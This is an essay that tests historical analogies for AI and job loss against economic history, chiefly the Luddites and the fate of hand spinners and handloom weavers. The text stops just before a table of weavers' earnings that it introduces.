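# Historical analogies for AI and job loss, checked against economic history

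## What a historical analogy claims about AI and jobs

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines or other labor-saving methods. Writers have worried about it since Aristotle. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the worry because it is software that can write, translate, program and analyze data, which until recently only people could do. Nobody can observe the labor market of 2040, so people who argue about it compare AI to the power loom, the tractor or the engine that replaced the horse, and say that what happened then will happen again.

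A historical analogy about AI and jobs has two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that an earlier technology spread and workers (or horses) fared in a certain way. The second is that AI resembles that technology in whatever respect produced that result. The conclusion is a forecast, often used to support a policy. In public, people argue mostly about the forecast and give much less attention to the history, although economic historians have argued over parts of it for more than a century.

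### The five comparisons

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. In the usual telling, they wrongly feared that machines would leave them without work. *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (Han, 2026) gives the reassuring version of this story, in which factories created whole new categories of work that far outweighed what the machines took away.

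Another analogy compares AI to the Industrial Revolution in Britain, when wages lagged for decades as factories multiplied, then rose permanently. On this view, AI will bring a hard transition followed by general prosperity. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) summarizes the lesson of industrialization as likely growth in the long run and inevitable shocks in the short run.

The alarming analogy is with horses, which pulled plows and wagons until engines did it more cheaply, and then their numbers collapsed. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* compares "Peak Horse" to a possible "Peak Human", arguing that machines now substitute for brains as well as for backs and hands.

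The analogy with farming, by contrast, suggests that workers displaced by AI will find other jobs. Most people once farmed, but few in rich countries do now, because workers moved into factory and office jobs. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists the mechanization of farming among the great transformations, with AI as the latest.

Soviet collectivization comes up less often. Around 1930 Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms to feed and staff its new industries, and millions died. People who cite it warn that a state rushing to transform its economy may sacrifice those whose old way of working hinders the change.

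### How a machine changes the demand for workers

Collectivization is mainly about force, while the other four comparisons are about the demand for labor. Economists use three terms for the ways machines change that demand. The *displacement effect* is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over their tasks. The *productivity effect* is the rise in demand for workers when machines cut costs and people buy more of the same goods or others. The *reinstatement effect* is the rise in demand for workers when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

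The balance among these effects is not fixed. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly.

The effect of a labor-saving machine on jobs depends on how much labor it saves and how much sales grow. Suppose 100 weavers make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, ten yards each. A new machine cuts the labor needed per yard by 80 percent, so each worker can now make fifty yards a day. If people keep buying 1,000 yards, the mill needs only 20 workers, and 80 jobs disappear. To keep all 100 workers, it must sell 5,000 yards, five times as much. If sales only double, to 2,000 yards, the mill needs 40 workers, and the other 60 have to find other work.

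The displaced weavers might find work making other goods. Suppose each weaver earns $10 a day, wages are the only cost, and competition keeps the price of cloth equal to its cost. Cloth used to sell for $1 a yard, and buyers spent $1,000 a day on it. It now sells for 20 cents a yard, and they buy twice as much for $400. That leaves them $600 to spend on shoes or furniture, which is exactly a day's pay for 60 workers at the old wage. This is the productivity effect working through other goods, and it is central to the optimists' case.

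It can also easily fail. Buyers must spend the $600 on things made by people rather than by more machines. The displaced weavers must be able to do the new work and live near it, or other people will get the jobs. If the mill's owner faces no competition and keeps the price up, much of the saving becomes profit, and the effect on jobs then depends on what the owner buys. Reinstatement can also help, because a bigger mill needs people to repair its machines and keep its accounts.

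Whether cloth sales double or quintuple depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) derives the effect on employment from this elasticity. Employment in an industry equals the quantity demanded divided by output per worker. If prices fall in step with productivity, a 1 percent gain in productivity changes employment by about (elasticity − 1) percent, so jobs grow when the elasticity is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The mill whose sales doubled after an 80 percent price cut faced an elasticity of about 0.43.

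The elasticity of demand for American cotton cloth has been both above and below that line. Labor productivity in the industry rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Bessen estimates the elasticity at 2.13 in 1810, when high prices kept most people from buying, and at 0.02 in 1995, when most people already had the cloth they wanted. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss. Bessen's model is limited as a guide to AI because it covers only machines that make each worker more productive. It leaves out machines that replace the worker altogether, which Bessen regards as rare.

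People can keep their jobs and still grow poorer, so counting jobs is not enough. The *real wage* is money wages divided by the cost of a fixed basket of goods. If pay rises by 10 percent and the cost of the basket by 20 percent, the real wage falls by about 8 percent. The *labor share* is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, and it can fall while real wages rise. For example, if output per worker grows by 50 percent and the real wage by 10 percent, and the prices of the basket and of output change at the same rate, a labor share of 60 percent drops to 44 percent. Workers can then buy more than before, but most of the added income goes to owners of capital and land.

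### The record of failed predictions

Economists have been forecasting the effects of machinery for about 250 years, and their record is poor. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reviews that record. In 1772, Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills that would exclude thousands from useful work. In 1935, the labor economist Ewan Clague expected displacement to keep outpacing job creation until age and death removed the surplus of older workers. In 1995, Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader who thought that within thirty years 2 percent of the world's labor force might be enough to produce everything people demanded. Thirty years later, most of the world's labor force is still working.

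David Ricardo, the most eminent economist of the period, changed his mind about whether machinery could hurt workers. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) contrast this claim with the collapse of handloom weavers' pay in those same years. By 1821 Ricardo reasoned that capitalists pay wages out of a limited fund, so money invested in machines may leave less for workers. Even then he thought this would happen only in limited circumstances, and he expected higher productivity to raise saving and, eventually, the demand for labor.

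Mokyr and colleagues conclude that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong. They give two reasons. Early machines could take over only a limited range of human activities, and they raised the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Forecasters also failed to imagine new products and the new industries that came with them. People who cite Mokyr and colleagues for reassurance tend to omit their qualification that, by many estimates, laborers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

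This record is a good reason to distrust forecasters who only list the jobs at risk, since threatened jobs are easier to see than future ones. It is weaker evidence about AI, which might do the future jobs as well. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, because the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read or make snap decisions. They still judged permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, partly because of comparative advantage: a person who is worse than a machine at everything can still give up less than the machine does to produce some things. People would then still have useful work, but it might not pay well, and they thought some workers' wages might need a supplement from public funds.

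### Simplified histories

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, think that even this picture makes the past look better than it was. They reviewed popular books and policy reports on automation and found much the same short history in most of them, usually just after the introduction. In this account, nearly everyone was poor for thousands of years, and then came British inventions and cheap goods. Some workers lost their jobs, others gained new ones, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people were much better off. A British commission on the future of work said in 2017 that the past is almost always the best guide to the future, but it covered technological and economic history since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argued in 2019 that a large fall in employment was unlikely, in part because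 earlier technological revolutions had raised employment on balance.

Schneider and Vipond call the result an "overly optimistic view" of how past shocks turned out. In nineteenth-century British bootmaking, one of their examples, mechanization destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000, a net national loss of only about 8,000. But the bootmakers who had held the old jobs did not move into the new ones.

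The bootmaking example also explains much of Schneider and Vipond's disagreement with Mokyr and colleagues, whom they name as opponents. Some scholars use "technological unemployment" only for a rise in the unemployment rate of a whole economy. Others use it whenever machines cost people their jobs, even if different people are hired elsewhere. Bootmaking is a severe case under the broad definition but hardly counts under the narrow one. The two sides disagree little about the total number of jobs, since Schneider and Vipond accept that more have appeared than vanished over two centuries.

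Their review is a critical reading of prominent texts, not a systematic count, and they allow for exceptions, such as a reasonably balanced historical survey in a 2019 report from MIT. Their argument implies that "it worked out last time" needs much more support than it usually gets, including evidence of whom it worked out for and how long that took. It does not imply that AI will turn out badly.

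### Four tests for an analogy

Foreign policy scholars have thought about this problem for longer than economists have, because leaders so often rely on analogies when they go to war. Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam, when officials reasoned from Munich, Korea and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* describes Khong's "analogical explanation" as the use of past cases to understand and evaluate a new situation and to predict the results of an action. An analogy therefore affects which forecasts and policies people accept. Anyone who agrees that office workers are like the farmhands of 1920 has partly accepted that they will find other work and that the government's job is to help them move, while agreeing that they are like horses means partly accepting that retraining is pointless.

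Analogies also persuade people. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* found in experiments that they raise Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. Opinions about jobs may be harder to change, but the finding is a reason to be suspicious of a comparison that immediately feels convincing.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, proposed a remedy in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). Donato (2024) describes the procedure in *A Framework for Foresight*. Decision-makers first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. May's rule of thumb was that a group unable to name at least three of each needed to keep talking. Neustadt and May's model was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's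 advisers took seriously the likeness between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, and dropped less instructive parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

AI resembles the Industrial Revolution in some ways. Inventors in both periods set out to replace labor, the disruption may be of similar scale, and new products may again create work that nobody has thought of. But the old machines replaced muscle and dexterity, while AI is aimed at thinking and reaches highly educated workers. Displaced workers today can also turn to welfare states that the handloom weavers never had. Four questions help in judging how much each similarity and difference matters.

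*Are the facts right?* Popular versions of a case often get the dates, the numbers or people's motives wrong, and an event that did not happen cannot support a forecast.

*Was the technology the cause?* Clague blamed machines for much of the unemployment of the 1930s. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that machines had little to do with it and blamed a failure of the price system. If Lonigan was right, we can learn little about automation from the Depression.

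A transfer condition is something that must be true of AI for the mechanism of a historical case to apply to it. The case of nineteenth-century cotton has at least two. Buyers must want much more of whatever AI makes cheap, and producers must still need people to make it.

*Was the case picked because it suits the conclusion?* Most historians start from a past event, but applied historians start from a present predicament and search the record for precedents, according to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*. Someone who searches with an answer in mind can usually find a case that supports it. In the American cotton industry, for example, jobs grew alongside mechanization before 1900, but the industry lost nearly all its workers after 1958. A fair test is to ask for a case that points the other way as well. Someone who cites the farmhands should also explain the horses, and vice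 versa.

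## What the Luddites attacked and what they wanted

Luddites in three parts of England broke different machines for different reasons, so each of the two common accounts of them fits only some. In the older account, ignorant workers feared technology and tried to smash it. In the newer one, they did not object to machines. Conniff (2011), for example, wrote in *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that technology "wasn't really the enemy".

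### War, hunger and the law

The risings began in a slump. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and from 1807 it blockaded French-controlled ports under its Orders in Council. In response, the United States closed its ports to British ships in 1809, which badly hurt the makers of Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire woolens. Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, describes how a speculative boom then collapsed, unemployment rose, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised food prices. By April 1812, cloth worth more than £1 million lay unsold in Yorkshire warehouses.

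Workers had few legal ways to respond. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime to band together for higher pay, though unions survived in several trades. Workers could still ask the state to enforce laws going back to the sixteenth century, which required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades and banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woolen cloth. Employers wanted these laws gone, and in 1809 Parliament repealed those covering the woolen industry. Weavers sent in mass petitions, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures, but won no real support from the government, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*.

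The stocking knitters of the Midlands had no better luck. In the spring of 1812 they collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson, thought they had "only Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", meaning the free-market followers of Adam Smith. Those followers prevailed in the House of Lords, which rejected the bill in July. Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

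### Nottinghamshire: an old machine and a new kind of stocking

The stocking frame was a hand-worked knitting machine that had been in use for about two hundred years. Most framework knitters worked in villages and rented their frames from hosiers, merchants who paid them by the piece. The knitters owed rent even when they had no work.

Knitters had long used wide frames, which produced a flat sheet of knitted cloth, to make pantaloons without any dispute. The trouble began when some hosiers started cutting stockings out of the sheet and sewing them up at the back. Knitters complained that these "cut-ups" were shoddy, ruined the trade's reputation and broke the royal charter of the Framework Knitters' Company. Women and apprentices could also make them with little training and for lower pay. Knitters also objected that piece rates were falling, that some hosiers paid in goods instead of cash,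 and that some hired "colts", workers who had not finished the apprenticeship that the law required.

The first attacks looked a lot like bargaining. In February 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled frames without damaging them by removing the jack-wires. According to Griffin, they left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behavior. The hosiers would not give way, and on March 11 a crowd at Arnold smashed fifty or sixty frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the county was fairly quiet until that agreement broke down in the autumn. In November a party of Luddites fought its way into the house of a hosier named Hollingworth, losing one man to gunfire. They broke all the wide frames but left the standard ones alone. By February 1812 the Luddites had smashed about a thousand machines, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000,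 according to The Victorian Web.

People at the time disagreed about whether the Luddites were reacting to new machinery. The *Nottingham Review* reported that men were breaking frames because of the worthless goods made on them, "not for being upon any new construction". The Duke of Newcastle blamed a new machine that let employers hire women in place of men. Both were partly right, because the frame was old but hosiers had found a use for it that made skilled knitters easier to replace. Some Luddites later also broke ordinary frames if the hosier paid low rates or, in some cases, if women operated them.

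### Yorkshire: a machine that ended a trade

The newer version of the story does not fit Yorkshire. Croppers there finished woolen cloth by cutting its raised nap level with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The work took years to learn, and the croppers had one of the strongest unions outside London. The gig mill raised the nap mechanically, and the shearing frame then cut it. The frames did not match the quality of good hand work (Binfield 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*), but they needed much less skill. Randall writes of the croppers that the frames "would entirely destroy their trade", and the mill owners who installed the frames also expected the croppers to become redundant.

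A cropper therefore had little to bargain over. In March 1812 a Mr. Smith, who owned shearing frames near Holmfirth, received a letter signed by "Ned Ludd Clerk". It gave him a week to take down "those detestable Shearing Frames" before at least 300 men came to destroy them. Armed men with blackened faces had been breaking frames around Huddersfield since February 22, and they chose their targets selectively. James Brook, a small master, had bought a shearing frame and then dismantled it in fear. The Luddites smashed it but left his hand shears undamaged. By early April most of the small workshops had no working frames left.

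The large mills still had their machines, and any master who went back to hand work would lose business to them. On the night of April 12, a large group of Luddites attacked Rawfolds mill, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting with soldiers behind a barricade of flagstones. Two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. After that, the Luddites mostly raided houses for guns.

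So the croppers did want to get rid of a technology, and changing its price or ownership would not have helped them much. Yorkshire cloth workers did not reject all machinery, though. In the 1780s they opposed scribbling engines, which prepared wool for spinning, but Griffin notes that they soon accepted them because the engines fitted into the small workshops where they already worked.

### Lancashire and Cheshire: power looms and bread

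In the cotton districts it is harder to say who was a Luddite. The target was the power loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit. Handloom weavers, whose piece rates were already falling, tried and failed to persuade manufacturers to limit its use. Informers among the weavers disagreed about much else but reported that the men were "determined to do away with those steam looms".

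Hunger brought many other people into the crowds. On April 13, 1812, Stockport spinners marched to Macclesfield with coal miners and carters and seized food. The next day they attacked the factories that housed power looms. A week later thousands of people besieged a mill at Middleton. Those killed in the fighting included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, but only two cotton workers. The mill's owners gave up their looms anyway, reportedly because nobody would insure them. On April 24 rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. That was the last big attack, and manufacturers elsewhere made no concessions on power looms.

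### Where the historians disagree

The most quoted phrase about the Luddites, "collective bargaining by riot", comes from Hobsbawm (1952), *The machine breakers*. Hobsbawm explained why breaking frames made sense for knitters who could not easily strike. They worked alone or in small groups scattered over many villages, and they had no strike fund. A hosier could always find someone hungry enough to replace a striker, but the replacement could not work on a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported on a strike against J. and George Ray, a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames and so could simply stop work. Most firms owned the frames themselves, and the clerk thought that destroying them was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on such employers.

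Hobsbawm applied his phrase to the Luddites of the East Midlands and to many earlier disputes, though writers often apply it to all the Luddites. He treated hostility to labor-saving machines as a separate kind of machine-breaking and counted the croppers among its most persistent examples. He thought this hostility was well founded but surprisingly weak outside a few trades.

E. P. Thompson gave the Luddites a much larger role in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). He described them as a "quasi-insurrectionary movement", always close to revolution, and argued that they rose because the state was abandoning the laws that had protected working people and forcing free markets on them. Malcolm Thomis replied in 1970 that Luddites were people who broke machines as a calculated policy. He saw no real connection with radical politics and thought that machine-breaking happened where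 trade unions were weak or missing. *The search for 'General Ludd'* (Navickas, 2005) treats these two views as the extremes of the debate. John Dinwiddy took a position between them, concluding that trade disputes and radical plots became entangled in the north in the later stages, but not in the Midlands.

The argument is hard to settle because so much of the evidence comes from magistrates and their spies, who had reasons to find a conspiracy. Randall thinks historians should stop choosing among industrial, radical and revolutionary explanations, since all three elements were present in proportions that varied by month and place. He also disputes Thomis's point about weak unions. The croppers had a formidable union, and the cotton weavers had organized a region-wide strike in 1808. Matthew Roberts, whose work Griffin reviews, found less trade unionism in the Nottinghamshire villages than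 in Nottingham itself, so Thomis may have been right about some of the knitters.

Binfield collected the Luddites' letters, songs and proclamations, which differ by region. Those from Nottinghamshire appeal to law and custom, those from Yorkshire are more menacing, and those from the northwest mix petitions and political economy with revolutionary talk. Binfield attributes the northwestern mixture to a new industrial population without old traditions to call on. Randall disagrees, because the cotton workers had well-organized unions and newcomers picked up ideas about customary rights very quickly.

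Binfield also argues that food prices and the loss of foreign markets hurt textile workers more than machines did, and that machines were just the easiest thing to attack. He bases this partly on how the movement ended. Soldiers and spies suppressed it, but the government also withdrew the Orders in Council, food became somewhat cheaper and some employers made concessions. His argument is convincing for the knitters but less so for the croppers, who faced the loss of their trade. Even so, the slump partly explains the timing of the croppers' attacks, and Randall suggests that the shearing frames' cost advantage might have mattered less if trade had been good.

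### Ned Ludd, the soldiers and the gallows

Nobody has shown that Ned Ludd existed. In the usual story, he was an apprentice who smashed stocking frames in 1779, either in a temper or because he took an order to "square his needles" too literally. Navickas gives the same date and places the incident in Leicester, but both details come from a book published in 1847. Anyone could use the name of General Ludd, the supposed commander. Captain Francis Raynes, who hunted Luddites around Manchester, concluded that the boldest man in each district took the title. A private in the Bolton militia, however, reported seeing the general with a pike and an unnaturally white face.

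The figure of 12,000 soldiers is roughly right. Randall puts about 7,000 regular troops in and around Manchester in 1812, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Local militia brought the total available to perhaps 35,000. The troops were guarding against food riots and a feared revolution as well as machine-breakers.

Claims about the 12,000 soldiers sent against the Luddites are often wrong. Hobsbawm wrote that they greatly outnumbered the army that Wellington "took into the Peninsula in 1808", a first expedition that sailed from Ireland with about 9,000 men. He was not the first to make the comparison, which historians took from Frank Darvall's 1934 book on the disturbances. Later versions leave out the date. Project Syndicate's *Death to Machines?* (2014) says the government sent more troops than were "then available to Wellington", and You On AI's *The Twelve Thousand Soldiers*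 compares them with the force he commanded "at that moment". But by the summer of 1812, Wellington had about 50,000 British and Portuguese troops at the battle of Salamanca. The claim that more soldiers faced the Luddites than faced Napoleon is even further from the truth.

Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, though Binfield mentions that a 1727 law had already made the destruction of machines a capital felony. The new law replaced an act of 1788, under which the maximum penalty for breaking stocking frames was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The government pushed the Frame Breaking Act through in a few weeks, over the objections of Lord Byron and others. The town clerk of Nottingham, who opposed the Luddites, had warned that informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man killed. Randall judges the act useless for prosecutions, though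 he thinks that fear of the gallows, along with more troops, helped quiet the Midlands.

It is not clear that anyone was executed under the 1812 act. The best-known candidate is James Towle, who took part in an attack on a lace factory at Loughborough in 1816. The University of Nottingham says Towle and his accomplices were executed under the act for breaking 54 lace machines. But the title of the printed trial report, which History of Information reproduces, gives the charge as firing at a watchman.

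The number executed depends on who counts as a Luddite. The authorities executed eight people at Lancaster in June 1812, according to History Workshop, including a boy of 16 and Hannah Smith, who was 53. Some of the eight had burned the Westhoughton mill, but others had broken into a house in Manchester. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering Horsfall. The judge's sentencing speech, in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013), shows that five of the others had attacked Rawfolds and nine had stolen arms or robbed houses. Towle was hanged in November 1816 and six more of the Loughborough gang in 1817, as Chloe (2025) recounts on a University of Nottingham blog.

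That makes 32. The real number may be higher, since a special court also tried rioters at Chester in 1812. Some lists add the three leaders of the Pentrich rising of June 1817, but they were executed for treason after a march that had more to do with politics than with their work, as *The Pentrich Rising* explains.

### The "Luddite fallacy"

Economists later used the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labor-saving machines cause lasting, economy-wide unemployment. This belief supposedly overlooks the productivity effect. The radical journalist William Cobbett made a similar argument in an 1816 open letter to the Luddites, telling them that the wages a machine saved would go to workers elsewhere.

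Even if Cobbett was right, his argument did not address the Luddites' complaints. Their letters and posters are about particular frames, prices and employers. One poster accused a Nottingham hosier, Charles Lacy, of reducing 700 knitters to poverty by making fraudulent lace. The croppers wanted to save their trade. The Luddites' recorded demands do not depend on any view about the total number of jobs in Britain. They did have to believe that a man who lost his trade would not find another as good, which was reasonable in 1812.

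Baron Thomson, the judge at York, described what the Luddites thought more accurately than many economists have. He told the condemned men that they had suffered from a "strange delusion" that machinery in the woolen industry harmed "the hands that were employed in another way in it", meaning people who did the same work without machines. The croppers, however, were right about the harm. They and the mill owners expected the same effects from the shearing frame but disagreed over whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

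*Death to Machines?* credits the Luddites with an economic theory about pay. Under this theory, if a machine does for $5 an hour what a worker does for $10, employers will buy machines until the worker accepts $5, and the wage will keep falling as machines improve. The article replies that wages in general did not fall this way, because machines made goods cheaper and most workers could still do things that machines could not. Croppers were among the exceptions, because the shearing frame could do their whole job.

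The Luddites did not claim that machines would reduce the total number of jobs, so later factory jobs did not prove them wrong, contrary to the reassuring version of the analogy. Britain could gain more jobs than it lost while the croppers lost their livelihoods, much as the old bootmakers did later.

### The Luddites as a model for workers facing AI

The technology journalist Brian Merchant defends the Luddites at length in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He argues that they understood machinery well and fought owners who used it to drive down pay and escape the rules of the trade. He compares those owners to the heads of companies such as Amazon and Uber. He concludes that workers facing AI should ask who benefits from a machine and demand a say in how employers use it. Merchant often quotes the letter to Mr. Smith, whose writer wanted a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality"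 and so would presumably have accepted machinery that did no such harm.

Merchant's reading is well supported in Nottinghamshire, where the knitters used the machine every day and were arguing over prices and quality. Earlier Lancashire history also offers some support. Hobsbawm notes that the rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. The reading fits the croppers less well, because a say in how the shearing frame was used would have helped them only if they could have rejected it altogether.

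SE Gyges gives the most hostile reply in *Against the Luddites*, calling the movement a violent defense of guild privilege and male supremacy. Gyges cites the Cambridge historian Richard Jones, who described the Luddites as a relatively elite group that never numbered more than a couple of thousand, in an industry that employed a million. The Luddites wanted to keep out people who had not served an apprenticeship, many of whom were poorer than they were. Gyges prefers Marx's view that workers had to learn to attack the ownership of machines instead of the machines themselves.

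Some of this is unfair. Scottish cotton spinners, who were not Luddites, committed the worst violence against women described in Gyges's essay. Nottinghamshire Luddites did break some frames because women were working them, but in April 1812 two men shot and wounded a hosier, William Trentham, who was said to have cut the pay of two women and to have told them to complain to Ned Ludd. The small number of Luddites also doesn't mean that few people supported them. The town clerk of Nottingham complained that he could hardly find a knitter who was not "heart and soul" with them.

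The point about outsiders is better, and it applies to AI. If translators or lawyers kept AI out of their work, they would protect their own incomes, but their clients would go on paying higher prices. They would also shut out less-trained people who could do the work with AI. A defender of the Luddites has to explain why the people already in a trade should decide for everyone else whether it adopts new technology.

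Binfield objects to borrowing the name, whether as an insult or as praise, because the Luddites' grievances belonged to a particular time. Their methods certainly did too, since breaking frames suited people who could not legally organize and whose employers' property stood unguarded in hundreds of cottages. Such attacks sometimes delayed mechanization. According to Hobsbawm, riots by Wiltshire cloth finishers in 1802 kept machinery from spreading there until after the war. Attacks could also drive the work away, as they did at Loughborough, where the lace factory's owner, John Heathcoat, moved production to Devon. A company that runs its AI in distant data centers would not need to move, because its machines are already far from the workers they affect.

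Workers today can usually bargain without rioting. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI in writing. Nottingham hosiers also signed agreements in 1811, but other hosiers kept paying less and the agreements collapsed. The knitters then needed a law binding every employer in the trade, but Parliament refused to pass one.

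## What happened to hand spinners and handloom weavers

Textile machines replaced hundreds of thousands of hand spinners after about 1770 and, later, most handloom weavers. What happened to these workers is a good test of the reassuring account of the Industrial Revolution, in which people who lost their jobs to machines soon found others about as good.

### The end of hand spinning

Before the 1770s, women and children spun Britain's yarn on spinning wheels, mostly at home. Dealers supplied the wool, cotton or flax and paid for the yarn by the piece. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people did this work, or 8 percent of the British population. The historian Craig Muldrew had earlier suggested perhaps 10 percent for England. By either estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of work outside farming, and according to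 *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), it employed up to a fifth of all women and children. Many of them spun only when they had no farm work, so their work amounted to fewer than 700,000 full-time jobs. But Humphries and Schneider calculate from the supply of fiber that Britain may have needed over 500,000 full-time spinners as early as 1750.

Spinning paid badly. A woman could support herself by it, but she could hardly support children. Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* reports that pay did not rise during the eighteenth century and that dealers could act together to hold it down. The economic historian Robert Allen disputes these low estimates because he thinks high wages made the spinning machines worth inventing. If Allen is right, spinners lost even more income when the machines replaced them.

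In the early 1700s, hand spinners needed over 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). In 1780, a worker using Samuel Crompton's new machine, the mule, needed 2,000 hours, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules had cut that to 300. Cotton spinning was the easiest to mechanize, so factories took it over first, followed by wool and flax spinning. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which may be the earliest proposal for a tax on automation. Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire that year but did nothing about it.

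Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared accounts of women's work from different dates. Around 1770 Arthur Young, who toured England writing about farming, found plenty of work for women and reported spinning in more than half the places he described. Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797 found only a handful of places short of work. By 1834 women's work was much scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered a royal commission on poor relief, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none.

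These surveys covered different places, which could distort the comparison, so Schneider matched the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Young had found spinning in more than 40 percent of them and a shortage of women's work in only one. By 1834 spinning had disappeared from all of them, and half had little or irregular work for women. Grain farmers also needed fewer workers in these years, so machines were not the only cause of the shortage of work, but a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

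### What replaced the spinners' income

Factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had usually earned, so a hand spinner who got a mill job might have been better off, but few could get one. The early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote valleys, while hand spinners lived all over the country, usually with husbands or fathers who had other work. The mills had few jobs for men, so families had little reason to move. Many owners recruited orphans from the parish instead. Steam engines later let owners build mills in towns, but much of the work then went to men. Schneider finds that in 1851 less than 1 percent of the population worked in the new factory jobs, and that men and boys held more than half of them.

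Another possibility is that the spinners became weavers. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* says that many did, and Acemoglu and Johnson also count former spinners among the thousands who took up weaving. They argue that expanding trade absorbed the workers displaced from spinning but not those displaced from weaving. Figures in their own paper cast doubt on the claim about spinning. Factories and handlooms together employed about 168,000 people in cotton in 1788 and 366,000 in 1820. Even if former spinners had taken all the additional jobs, that would account for less than a third of Schneider's 700,000. Most of the new weavers also lived in the northern textile districts, so these jobs did not help spinners in Suffolk.

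Some of the others surely found work elsewhere, but no source shows how many. Humphries and Schneider argue that most families fell back on men's wages, which had not yet risen enough to support a household, and on parish relief, whose cost soared. The New Poor Law of 1834 was meant to cut that cost by discouraging early marriage and large families. Officials made half-hearted efforts to move people to the factory districts.

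The 1834 replies report too little work for the women who wanted it. This is hard to reconcile with other scholars' argument that women left paid work by choice, because they preferred housework or leisure. Schneider adds that the share of British women in paid work did not return to its preindustrial level until the 1980s.

Hand spinning is an extreme case, as Schneider concedes. Few jobs have employed so many people, and few machines have raised output per worker more than a hundredfold in seventy years. Schneider and Vipond see its scale as a reason to study this period, because a forecast based only on the milder changes of recent decades would miss a shock this large. The spinners' history doesn't establish whether AI will be such a shock, but it shows that a country can grow richer while a large group of displaced workers goes short of work for half a century.

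### The weavers' good years

Cheap yarn had to be woven, and until the nineteenth century people did nearly all weaving by hand, so demand for weavers rose. This was the productivity effect in a neighboring task. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings (£2) for a four-day week. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, describes so many farm laborers leaving for the loom that farmers had to raise wages to keep enough workers.

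The shortage of weavers also gave inventors a reason to replace them. In 1784 some Manchester gentlemen told Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, that the mills would soon spin more cotton than anyone could weave. Cartwright had never seen a person weave, but he patented a power loom the next year. The story appears in Guest's 1823 account, in *The Steam Loom*. The first machine needed two strong men, who could not work it for long. Cartwright's later weaving mill at Doncaster failed. One lasting problem was that the loom had to stop while a worker treated the threads with paste. Thomas Johnson solved this in 1803 with a separate machine that prepared all the threads beforehand. In 1806 manufacturers around Manchester began building steam-loom factories that worked.

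### Earnings fell before the power loom spread

Acemoglu and Johnson's figures do not fit well with the usual account, in which the power loom caused weavers' wages to collapse. A summary of their paper, MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), says that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed "as a result". The table below combines the paper's figures with a count of looms for 1829 that R. A. Slaney, an MP, gave to the House of Commons. The earnings and the numbers of weavers come from figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. The family in Colne, a town in Lancashire, has six members.

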